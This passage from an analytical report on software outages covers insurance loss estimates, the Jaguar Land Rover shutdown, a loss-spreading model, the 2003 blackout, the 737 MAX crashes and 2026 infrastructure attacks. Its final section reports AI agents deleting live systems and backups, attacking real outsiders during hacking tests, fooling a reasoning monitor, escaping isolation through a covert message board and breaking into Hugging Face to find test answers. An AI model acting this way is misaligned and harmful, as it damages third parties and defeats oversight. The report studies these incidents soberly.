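| Parametrix (Fortune 500 only) | $540 million to $1.08 billion |
| Guy Carpenter's *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024) | $300 million to $1 billion |
| CyberCube | $400 million to $1.5 billion |

Gorelick (2024) reported at the time that Guy Carpenter, which arranges insurance for insurers, and CyberCube, which models cyber risks for them, both expected most of the damage to be uninsured. One reason is that policies have a *waiting period*, and Guy Carpenter says they typically pay for lost business only after the first 4 to 12 hours. A shop with an eight-hour waiting period receives nothing if its tills work again after six. Large companies also agree to bear the first part of any loss themselves, and often buy less cover than a long outage would cost them.

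Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on* reports that people in the industry later called the outage's financial effect on insurers negligible. A small insured loss is weak evidence that an outage did little damage, because the policies exclude short outages, even those that affect many companies.

The estimates of total loss also disagree. Guy Carpenter lists a range of $1–3 billion from another modelling firm, Guidewire, and labels it an economic estimate. If that means the whole loss, its upper end is little more than half of the $5.4 billion that Parametrix calculated for 124 companies alone. The Parametrix figure is probably accurate only to within a factor of a few.

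### Jaguar Land Rover in 2025

In late August 2025 a cyberattack forced the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) to shut down its computers and stop making cars for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit set up by the insurance industry (Computer Weekly, *M&S, Co-op attacks a ‘Category 2 cyber hurricane’, say UK experts*), estimated that the attack cost the UK £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6–2.1 billion. *Jaguar Land Rover attack most economically damaging cyber event to hit UK* (Wells, 2025) reports that it affected more than 5,000 organisations and that nearly all of the cost came from lost production, not from stolen data.

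The Centre did not have JLR's internal figures. It worked from public data on finances, sales and suppliers, according to Plant Services' *Cyberattack monitoring group estimates Jaguar hack cost UK $2.5 billion* (2025). Other analysts had estimated that JLR was losing about £50 million a week, according to Retail Systems' *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'*. Over five weeks that is £250 million, roughly a quarter of the company's loss in the Centre's model. The Centre also counted the cost of recovery and a gradual restart, but these would have to be very expensive to explain the whole difference.

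Official statistics provide an independent check on the £1.9 billion estimate. The UK's Office for National Statistics found that vehicle manufacturing fell by 28.6% in September 2025, which took 0.17 percentage points off that month's GDP. The UK's GDP is about £250 billion a month, so the loss was a little over £400 million. Part of this loss came from a commercial vehicle manufacturer restructuring its plants, but the figure also leaves out October, suppliers in other industries and the cost of repairing computers. The official data are compatible with the £1.9 billion estimate but directly confirm only a fraction of it.

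The ONS first estimated that the economy had shrunk by 0.1% that month, then revised this to growth of 0.1%. The revision was slightly larger than the effect of the fall in vehicle manufacturing on GDP. The stoppage at one of the country's largest manufacturers was thus easy to see in the figures for its industry, but its effect on GDP was close to the margin of error. Still, in the three months to October, vehicle manufacturing fell by 17.7% and was the largest contributor to a 0.1% fall in GDP.

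JLR's losses spread differently from NotPetya's. National Technology News' *Jaguar Land Rover hack estimated at £1.9bn as fallout hits suppliers* says that the Centre attributed more than half of the cost to JLR, so the passed-on loss was smaller than the direct loss, rather than four times as large as with NotPetya. Suppliers bore much of JLR's passed-on loss, whereas NotPetya had no clear effect on suppliers overall. This may be because some suppliers depend more on a single customer. A company that sells parts to FedEx usually has other buyers, but a small firm near a JLR factory may make door panels that fit no other car. The NotPetya study offers weak evidence of the same pattern. Suppliers with four or fewer customers in the victim's industry saw profits fall by 1.3 points of assets, although this result is only marginally significant.

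Credit was again a buffer. This time the British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to keep money flowing to JLR's suppliers. Insurance was less useful to the suppliers. Wells quotes the Centre's warning that policies often cover the failure of a supplier but may not cover disruption at a critical customer, which is what these firms faced.

### A model of how losses spread between industries

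Economists who want to estimate the passed-on loss from an outage that has not happened need a model. One of the simplest is the *inoperability input-output model*, which the engineer Yacov Haimes and colleagues adapted from Wassily Leontief's work on how industries buy from one another. *Inoperability* means the share of its normal output that an industry cannot produce. The model is a single equation:

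`x = A*x + c*`

Here `x` lists each industry's total inoperability, `c*` lists each industry's direct loss, and `A*` is a table of how strongly each industry depends on each of the others. The asterisks are part of the names, not multiplication signs. An industry's total loss is its direct loss plus the loss caused by failures in other industries.

Take an invented economy with two industries, payments and retail. A fault stops 40% of payments directly and does no direct harm to shops. Retail depends on payments with a weight of 0.5, so each 10% of payments that fail cost the shops 5% of their sales. Payments depend on retail with a weight of 0.1, because shops that sell less have fewer payments to process. The equation becomes:

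- payments' loss = 40% + 0.1 × retail's loss
- retail's loss = 0.5 × payments' loss

Substituting the second line into the first gives payments' loss = 40% + 0.05 × payments' loss. Payments therefore lose 40% ÷ 0.95, or about 42%, and retail loses half of that, about 21%. These losses build up in rounds. The original fault takes 20% from retail. That loss takes another 2% from payments, which takes another 1% from retail, and each further round is a twentieth of the one before.

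Now suppose that most shops accept cash and most shoppers carry some, so that the weight of 0.5 falls to 0.1. The fault itself is no smaller, but the result is very different:

| | Payments' loss | Retail's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Few shops can take cash (weight 0.5) | 42% | 21% |
| Most shops can take cash (weight 0.1) | 40% | 4% |

If retail normally sells $10 billion of goods a week, the fallback saves about $1.7 billion for each week of the outage. The weight is similar to "share with no working fallback" in the formula for reach. Spare suppliers also lower the weight. In the NotPetya study, customers with five or more suppliers behaved as if their weight were close to zero. The study found no effect on customers' customers, which suggests that the later rounds were small too.

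The model's accuracy depends on its weights, which are hard to measure. Analysts often derive them from what industries spend on one another. If shops spend 1% of their income on card processing, this method might give a weight of about 0.01 and predict that a 40% payment failure would reduce retail sales by only 0.4%. Shops actually depend on card processing much more than that, because customers who cannot pay do not buy the goods. Spending can also overstate dependence. A bakery spends a lot on flour, but with two weeks' supply in the storeroom it can withstand a short failure at the mill.

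The basic model also leaves out how long an outage lasts, so it gives the same percentage loss for an hour as for a month, even though cash and inventories run out over time. It assumes that effects grow in proportion to the initial disruption, which cannot hold in a very tightly connected economy. For example, with both weights at 0.9, it predicts that the payments sector would lose 211% of its output.

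### Testing Lloyd's $3.5 trillion scenario

Much larger models apply similar reasoning to the world economy. In October 2023 Lloyd's, the London insurance market, published a scenario in which a cyberattack on a major payments system costs the world $3.5 trillion over five years (Lloyd's, 2023). The United States would lose $1.1 trillion, China $470 billion and Japan $200 billion. The $3.5 trillion is an average over three levels of severity, and it includes secondary disruption to other industries and a fall in consumer confidence (Lloyd's, *Counting the economic cost*). The mildest version would cost $2.2 trillion (FStech, *Cyber-attack on major global payments system could 'lead to $3.5trn losses'*).

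No observed outage has come close to this. Converting each estimate into the time an economy takes to produce the same amount makes the gap easier to see:

| Event | Estimated loss | Equivalent in normal output |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion | About one hour for the world |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | $5.4 billion (direct, Fortune 500 only) | About an hour and a half for the United States |
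| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | £1.9 billion | About five and a half hours for the UK |
| Lloyd’s payments scenario | $3.5 trillion | About 12 days for the world |

These losses are not all measured in the same way, so the last column shows only their rough size. Even so, the scenario's loss is 350 times the White House's figure for NotPetya and about 650 times Parametrix's figure for CrowdStrike.

In the invented example, retail loses 21% of its output when few shops take cash. If every industry in the world lost that much, the outage would have to last about eight weeks to cost $3.5 trillion, or 12 days of world output. If they lost only 4%, it would have to last about ten months. The Visa and Rogers failures both ended within little more than a day. A loss of $3.5 trillion therefore needs a disruption far longer than any payment failure so far, or harm that continues after payments work again,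 for example because people no longer trust their banks. Lloyd's reasonably includes the second possibility, but past outages provide almost no evidence about how large that effect would be.

Lloyd's has an interest in persuading companies to buy insurance against cyberattacks, and the probability it gives for the scenario also deserves caution. The Record's *Lloyd’s of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* reports it as about 3.3%, or once in 30 years, but adds that the researchers did not consider the event likely. If that is a yearly chance, the average cost is about $117 billion a year, more than ten times the cost of NotPetya. The absence of such an attack so far is only weak evidence against this estimate, because at one in 30 a year the world would have about an even chance of going 20 years without one.

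In an older scenario, from 2017, Lloyd's estimated that an extreme failure of a cloud provider would cost $15–121 billion, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society. The Society also reports CyberCube's estimate that Amazon's outage of October 2025 affected more than 70,000 organisations and cost insurers between $38 million and $581 million. If insurers paid 10–20% of the total, as Parametrix assumed for CrowdStrike, the whole loss was about $200 million to $6 billion, which is below Lloyd's range. But the outage lasted less than a day and centred on one region, so it was not the extreme failure in Lloyd's scenario.

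The Cyber Monitoring Centre distinguishes outages by how many firms they hit and how badly. CIR Magazine's *CMC assesses M&S-Co-op attack as Category 2* reports that the Centre called the 2025 attacks on two British retailers "narrow and deep" and CrowdStrike "shallow and broad", and said the UK had not yet had an event that was both deep and broad. JLR's shutdown later that year affected thousands of firms but began at a single company. Lloyd's scenario assumes an event that is both deep and broad. Gofman proposed that regulators test the financial system against an attack 100 times larger than NotPetya, which would cost about $1 trillion. That number is also a judgement, but regulators can prepare for such an attack without believing that anyone can calculate its probability.

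## Cases where software moved or damaged equipment

Software in control equipment can cause physical harm without any service stopping. If a flight computer pushes an aircraft's nose down at the wrong moment, for example, people may die. The network failure of November 2026, by contrast, kept thousands of aircraft on the ground but did not make any of them fly badly.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a repeating loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. In a supermarket freezer, a thermometer measures the temperature, a controller decides whether the food needs cooling, and a compressor cools it. A fault at any point can spoil the food. If the thermometer shows −20°C when the freezer is at −5°C, the controller works as designed and leaves the compressor off.

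### The silent alarms of August 2003

On 14 August 2003 about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario lost electricity. Part of the cause was a fault in an alarm program at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company. The program did not command any equipment. It told the people who did when something had changed, so its failure broke the sensing part of the loop. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) gives the sequence:

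1. *14:14.* The alarm program stalled while processing an event. Operators received no more alarms, and the system had no way to warn them that the alarms had failed.
2. *14:41 to 15:08.* The server running the program failed. A backup took over its work, including the stalled program, and failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the first server and saw that everything on it was running, but the alarms were still frozen. They did not check with the control room.
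3. *15:05 to 15:41.* Three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected. Each loss pushed more power onto the lines that remained.
4. *15:39 to 16:08.* Smaller lines in northern Ohio failed under the extra load.
5. *16:06.* Another high-voltage line, Sammis-Star, disconnected. According to EEPower, this closed the main path into northern Ohio from the east and immediately overloaded lines in neighbouring areas. About six minutes later, much of the north-east had broken up into separate electrical islands.

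FirstEnergy's system was still collecting accurate data, but operators would have had to search for it screen by screen, and they had no reason to. They also received outside warnings, including a 14:32 call from a neighbouring power company about a line that had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operator dismissed the information because it did not match the screens. Optus's call centre staff made a similar mistake in 2025 when customers told them that emergency calls were failing.

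The operators had about an hour between losing the first line and losing Sammis-Star. Investigators concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider blackout by disconnecting part of the Cleveland area, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. The task force thought cutting about 1,500 megawatts of demand would have been enough, roughly 2.4% of the 61,800 megawatts the blackout eventually cut off.

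It is debatable whether the 2003 blackout was a software disaster. The faulty alarm program had about four million lines of code, according to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004). The final report put most of the blame on FirstEnergy's training, communications and tree trimming. NERC, which set the grid's reliability standards, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) and blames the decisions of people and organisations. According to IT World Canada, the task force's interim report had said that the software failure "may have contributed significantly", and this seems about right. Working alarms would not have stopped the trees from disconnecting the lines, but they would have given the operators a chance to respond. The operators would still have had to decide to black out part of a city.

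### Deaths in the blackout

Power took up to four days to return in parts of the United States, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The task force cites estimates that the outage cost the United States $4–10 billion. It also reports that Canada's GDP was down 0.7% that August. That is about four times the percentage that Jaguar Land Rover's shutdown took off British GDP in September 2025.

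In the best-known estimate of deaths, a 2012 study titled *Lights Out*, Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated about 90 excess deaths in New York City. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* reports that accidental deaths in the city rose by about 122% and other deaths by 25%, with the largest increase among people aged 65–74. As with the hospital attacks, most of these deaths would have been hard to identify individually.

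New York had about 8 million residents, so 90 deaths is about 11 per million. If everyone affected by the blackout had faced the same risk, it would have killed more than 500 people. This estimate is unreliable because New Yorkers depend unusually heavily on lifts and underground trains. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* reports that rescuers had to free people from lifts about 800 times during the blackout. It also found that power outages in the Tokyo area had little effect on deaths.

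Spain's blackout of 28 April 2025, which lasted about ten hours, is another comparison, but only for the effects of losing power. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, estimated 147 excess deaths over three days, or about three per million people. The 95% confidence interval runs from −35 to 330, so the true number could be zero or about twice the estimate. Officials had confirmed seven deaths.

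### Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had flight software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was pointing too high. Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that Indonesian investigators later found was wrong by about 21 degrees. The aircraft's flight-control software, MCAS, repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots repeatedly pulled it up. After about 12 minutes the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a false sensor reading activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

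The evening before the first crash, another crew flew the same Lion Air aircraft with the same faulty sensor. They switched off the motor that MCAS was using, adjusted the tail with a hand wheel and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also switched off the motor, but they could not turn the wheel, apparently because the aircraft was flying so fast that the air pressed too hard on the tail. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

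Ethiopian investigators blamed the software. American investigators agreed that it was central but thought the Ethiopian report said too little about how the crew had flown the aircraft. Both can be right, and pilots will sometimes fail when a design gives them only a few minutes to diagnose an unfamiliar fault.

Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX fleet when it had about 387 aircraft. All of them had the same weakness, but the software did nothing dangerous until a sensor failed, so only two aircraft, about 0.5% of the fleet, crashed. Those crashes killed 346 people, and more would probably have followed. After the first crash, the US aviation regulator estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the software stayed the same. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came less than five months later. Boeing's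 fix compares readings from the two sensors and no longer lets the software push the nose down repeatedly.

### Stuxnet and the Ukrainian power cuts

Deliberate attacks that damage equipment are rarer than accidents like the 737 MAX crashes and the 2003 blackout. SiliconANGLE's *The CrowdStrike bug and the risk of cascading failures* (2024), by an executive at an industrial security company, describes Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, as the first notable attack of this kind. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Stuxnet had destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran replaced them within months and continued to enrich uranium.

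The Stuxnet attack on Natanz took a great deal of preparation. The security company Symantec estimated that five to ten developers spent about six months on Stuxnet, not counting other staff. The attackers also reportedly tested it on real centrifuges, which would be hard to obtain for someone working only through a computer. Stuxnet infected about 100,000 computers worldwide but is known to have damaged equipment only at Natanz.

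On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three regional power companies in Ukraine. They had been inside the companies' computer networks for at least six months. The companies restored power in one to six hours, mainly by sending crews to substations to work the switches by hand, and they ran parts of the grid manually for months afterwards. A second attack, in December 2016, cut off part of Kyiv for about an hour, and engineers again restored power by hand. The security company Dragos later argued that the second attack was meant to cause lasting physical damage but failed. The United States has charged Russian military intelligence officers over both attacks.

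Neither power cut is known to have killed anyone. Ukrainian companies still had equipment that people could operate on site and staff who knew how to do it. A more automated grid might have taken longer to recover.

### Physical effects reported in 2026

Attacks on control equipment became more common in 2026, and official accounts mostly describe short disruptions. In July, CISA (2026) said that attackers linked to Iran had disrupted programmable logic controllers, small computers that run industrial machinery, in water, energy and local government, causing operational disruption and financial loss. The advisory, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), says that this happened only "in a few cases". The number of victims is unclear, and CSIS's *The Iranian Cyber Threat to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* noted that CISA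 had not confirmed a number in its original warning.

Days later, on 26 and 27 July, attackers hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota (Vicens, 2026, *Minnesota IT officials disclose ‘coordinated cyberattack’*). Braham, a town of about 1,700, seems to have been the worst affected. The attack shut down its well and treatment plant (WaterWorld, 2026, *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*). Staff isolated the system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in about 90 minutes, while the town's water tower kept residents supplied (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

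Other towns switched to manual operation. The City of Maple Plain (2026) declared an emergency for two days but never lost its water supply. Security Today (2026) reports that local officials found no harm to water quality or physical infrastructure.

The FBI counted incidents in at least seven states (University of Minnesota Water Resources Center, *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems*, 2026). Michigan reported attacks on nine systems and said all were operating safely (AP, *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks*, 2026). But US officials said some utilities had told residents to boil their water (Lyngaas, *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*, 2026). Minnesota's IT agency had said on 28 July that it knew of no current requests for residents to change their water use, so the notices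 were probably in other states. A boil-water notice is a precaution and does not show that anyone drank unsafe water.

Outside the United States, some of the reported effects were larger:

- *Britain.* Hackers linked to Iran shut a small power plant for four days, according to a Telegraph report summarised in Ynet's *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days* (2026). Officials said the wider grid was never in danger. Jones (2026), in *UK power facility disabled for days after suspected state-linked cyberattack*, places it in a wave of attacks on vulnerable industrial devices.
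- *France.* An attack disrupted refrigeration at about 700 supermarkets, according to Bosch (2026), in *French Supermarket Cyberattack Exposes Potential Risks for U.S. Grocers*. US agencies issued advice on protecting refrigeration systems the following month, as Coker (2026) reports in *CISA, FBI Urge Action to Protect Industrial Refrigeration Networks*.
- *Several Western countries.* Meduza's *Russia-linked hackers are exploiting poorly secured industrial systems* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that found attacks had burst pipes, spoiled food and started fires.

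The burst pipes and fires are the clearest examples of physical damage in these reports, but the accounts of them come from journalists rather than an official inquiry.

### Fewer machines, and more harm from each

| Case | What the fault or attack reached | Physical result |
|---|---|---|
| **CrowdStrike, 2024** | About 8.5 million office computers and servers | Lost services; no reliable count of deaths |
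| **737 MAX, 2018–19** | Two aircraft | 346 deaths |
| **Stuxnet** | One enrichment plant | About 1,000 centrifuges destroyed |
| **Ukraine, 2015** | Three power companies | 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours |
| **Minnesota, 2026** | More than 30 water systems | One treatment plant stopped for about 90 minutes; no known illness |
| **France, 2026** | About 700 supermarkets | Disrupted refrigeration |

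Faults in control equipment have reached far fewer machines than CrowdStrike's file did, but they can do much more harm through each one. The harm per machine, which is the last factor in the formula for reach, varies widely. The two crashes killed an average of 173 people per aircraft, while the Minnesota attacks did almost no harm.

The 2003 blackout is an exception. The fault was in one company's alarm system, but 50 million people lost power because the equipment was physically connected and each failed line overloaded others. A water plant in Braham is not connected to the next town's in this way. A small software fault can therefore have very widespread effects when machinery is physically connected, provided the network is already under strain and nobody steps in.

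### What keeps the damage small

**Varied equipment.** Rid argued that attackers have to tailor destructive software to its target, and Stuxnet supports this. America's water supply is divided among tens of thousands of local departments, so an attack that works on one plant may do nothing at the next. But equipment varies less than the number of departments suggests. Attackers reached more than 30 Minnesota systems in two days and 700 French supermarkets in one attack, so many of the victims probably shared a product or a way of connecting to it. CISA names only three manufacturers whose controllers attackers are known to have targeted. As more sites buy the same equipment and manage it over the Internet, common-mode failures will become more likely in machinery too.

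**Mechanical safety devices.** A spring holds a pressure relief valve closed until the pressure gets too high, and nobody can change its strength over a network. Physical safeguards like this can prevent harm when software fails. The designers of the Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer, relied on software to prevent overdoses, although an earlier model had physical safeguards. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients, several of whom died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the accidents, found that the earlier model had some of the same software errors, but there the errors blew fuses instead of causing overdoses.

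Protective devices guard only against the dangers their designers had in mind. In the 2003 blackout, automatic switches disconnected lines and generators before they could burn out. This spread the blackout and did not help people stuck in lifts, but it left most of the equipment fit to restart within days. Many modern versions of these switches are small computers, so a software fault could in principle disable both a machine and its protection.

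**Manual control and stored supplies.** The water stored in Braham's tower gave staff time to restart the plant. They later disconnected the plant from the Internet, so nobody can now change the treatment from outside the building. This is safer, but the town has only two public works employees and says hiring another would strain its budget.

Manual control also becomes less effective as more sites fail. Suppose a power company has 20 crews, and each takes an hour to reach and restart a substation. They could restore 30 substations in two hours, but 300 would take 15 hours. Automation makes this worse if companies then employ fewer crews, or if the remaining staff lose the skills CISA worries about. People may have only minutes to take over an aircraft or a chemical reaction.

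The attacks on Natanz and Ukraine took months of work, but AI may be reducing how much work such attacks require from people. In August 2026 US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-assisted tools to write programs for interfering with Siemens controllers, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University. The Center describes the activity as mostly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destruction, although the headline of TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* describes it as hitting US infrastructure "at an unprecedented scale".

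The FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) describes breached systems and stolen data, not damaged machinery. To break a machine, an attacker has to get into its controller and also know how the machine will respond. AI can help predict the response where manuals and designs are available, but it cannot so easily replace a test on the real equipment. Stopping a plant requires much less knowledge, which may be why most of the attacks in 2026 did no more than that.

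## AI agents that caused outages or broke into systems

In the attacks on Siemens controllers, people picked the targets and used AI to help. Since late 2025, AI agents have also taken damaging actions themselves, although nobody had asked them to do any damage. Some did so during ordinary work, and others during tests of hacking ability, when they attacked organisations that had nothing to do with the test.

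### Kiro and Amazon's cost-reporting service

Kiro is Amazon's AI agent for writing and changing software. Four people told the Financial Times that in mid-December 2025 engineers let it change a system used by Amazon's cloud customers. Kiro chose to delete the environment it was working on and build it again. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the resulting interruption lasted 13 hours.

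Amazon says the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". According to the company, the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions. The company also says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption. Amazon's statement doesn't give the length of the interruption, so the company may be describing 13 hours as brief.

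The two sides disagree mostly about blame. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026) reports that Kiro's changes normally need approval from two people, but that in this case Kiro had the same permissions as its operator. Amazon is right that a person with those permissions could have done the same thing. But The Verge doubts that an engineer would scrap and rebuild a system just to make a change, except in dire circumstances. The deletion happened because the agent judged poorly and had the permissions to carry out its decision. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems, which should help with both problems.

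The Cost Explorer outage lasted nearly as long as Amazon's failure of October 2025 but did far less harm. Many other services depended on the database that failed in October, while few people urgently need a report on their cloud spending. Customers in other regions could also still use Cost Explorer.

Amazon employees also told the Financial Times about a second outage, involving the AI tool Amazon Q Developer. One senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon denies that a second event affected its cloud business. But The Decoder also quotes it as saying that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", which suggests that something happened internally. In a separate statement about its shopping site, Amazon acknowledged an incident in which an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. It said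 none of the site's recent outages involved code written by AI.

Amazon has an interest in playing down Kiro's part. It sells the tool and, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, set a goal for 80% of staff to use it every week. The Financial Times relied on anonymous sources, so its account is also hard to check.

### PocketOS loses its database and its backups

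PocketOS makes booking software for rental businesses. In April 2026, a coding agent misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the company's live database and all its backups in nine seconds. The agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 through Cursor, a programming tool. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports a 30-hour outage and significant data loss, including reservations and customer records. The entry is an AI-written summary in a public incident monitor, so its details are less reliable than its outline of the case.

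The deletion took nine seconds, and the outage lasted about 30 hours. Nobody watching the agent could realistically have stopped it in time, so any effective safeguard had to be in place beforehand.

The agent must have had permission to delete both the live data and the backups, though the OECD's entry does not describe its permissions. A backup gives little protection if whatever destroys the original can also reach the copy. Maersk recovered its directory in 2017 only because a power cut had disconnected one copy from the network. No safeguard seems to have stopped the deletion at PocketOS, and the damage was limited mainly because the database belonged to one fairly small supplier. The supplier's customers suffered too, and someone arriving to collect a rental might have found that the business had no record of the booking.

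### The UK test of Claude Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what advanced AI models can do. In July 2026 it gave seven models a hacking exercise in which they had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI gave the models Internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full abilities.

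AISI ran the exercise 122 times. In ten runs, agents also acted against real people and organisations on the Internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports the figure of nine in 43 for Mythos 5.

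In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. A member of the public suspected the code was malicious and opened it only on an isolated system. Other agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. AISI's security staff noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour.

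AISI (2026) still reported in October that the incident had caused no real-world harm. But its first report said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided because people were vigilant, not because a technical barrier prevented it.

Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open Internet access and disabled filters. AISI accepts that its choices contributed. Some instructions misled the agents into thinking they could not solve the task within its intended limits, and nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone. But agents also attacked real people in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

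A later experiment makes it harder to blame the set-up alone. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, though Mythos 5 was worse.

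Anthropic describes four incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no Internet access, but someone had connected the exercises to the Internet by mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target, downloaded its users' data and deleted records. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed.

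Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After closer study, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. Anthropic also tested an AI monitor that reads a model's reasoning. The monitor accepted Mythos 5's claim that nothing was real and would have missed the incident.

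### The incident OpenAI called unprecedented

The largest known case also began in July 2026 with a test of hacking ability. OpenAI was running agents on isolated computers. The agents had no direct Internet access, but they could use an internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that agents used this service to exchange messages and reach the Internet, both without permission.

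The agents also used the package service so heavily that by 4 July it had stopped working. They do not seem to have intended this outage, which was against their interests because they depended on the service. The cause was the volume of activity, as it was with the flood of messages from El Dorado.

OpenAI's security team closed one of the routes the agents had used and rebuilt the service, but the company did not deal with the cause of the outage. The leaders of the response did not know about the agents' message board, although another team had seen signs of it in late May. By 8 July the agents had set up a new board and were back on the Internet.

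Some agents were stuck on test problems and searched for the answers. They guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, might have them. Over several days they broke into its systems, ran programs on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data, in what OpenAI (2026) called "an unprecedented cyber incident".

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several login credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models and data on the company's site, which other organisations build on. The company had to rebuild the affected machines and replace credentials. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or the availability of its products.

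Hugging Face stopped the intrusion before it knew who was behind it. It tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with commercial AI models, but their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. It then used an open model on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face now advises others to have such a model ready before they need it.

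OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI was already monitoring agents' reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these tests. OpenAI says the monitoring system it had by late August, improved using lessons from the incident, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It also found that agents compromised infrastructure over 100 times less often when it tested them with the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but OpenAI designed the test after the incident.

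Independent investigators estimated that about 1,200 agents used the message board, sending 70,000 messages in one week, and that about 700 were involved in the attack (Tuquero, 2026, *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*). Some agents refused to take part, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical" and withdrew.

The agents gained nothing, because OpenAI's scoring did not require the information they were looking for. Their narrow aim probably limited the damage. They were trying to get answers to a test, and shutting down Hugging Face or destroying what it hosted would not have helped.

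OpenAI's account has had some outside scrutiny. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at the company for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. Their investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, so it is much less useful for checking what OpenAI missed in May or how it responded after 19 July.

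### AI's part in the November 2026 outages

After several large outages within days of one another in November 2026, many people online suspected AI agents. Markwayne Mullin, the US homeland security secretary, suggested that AI systems able to write and change code could be contributing, Walker reports. Little public evidence supports this. Microsoft said its outage did not stem from "AI / agents", according to Grantham-Philips and colleagues, and official accounts of the air traffic failure describe a technician installing a device.

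The best case for a connection is the failure at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency. Its internal network for classified messages began to fail on Tuesday 17 November. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said some systems had not come back up as expected after staff patched them. The patches were for PHP, a programming language that many websites use. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources for the same explanation.

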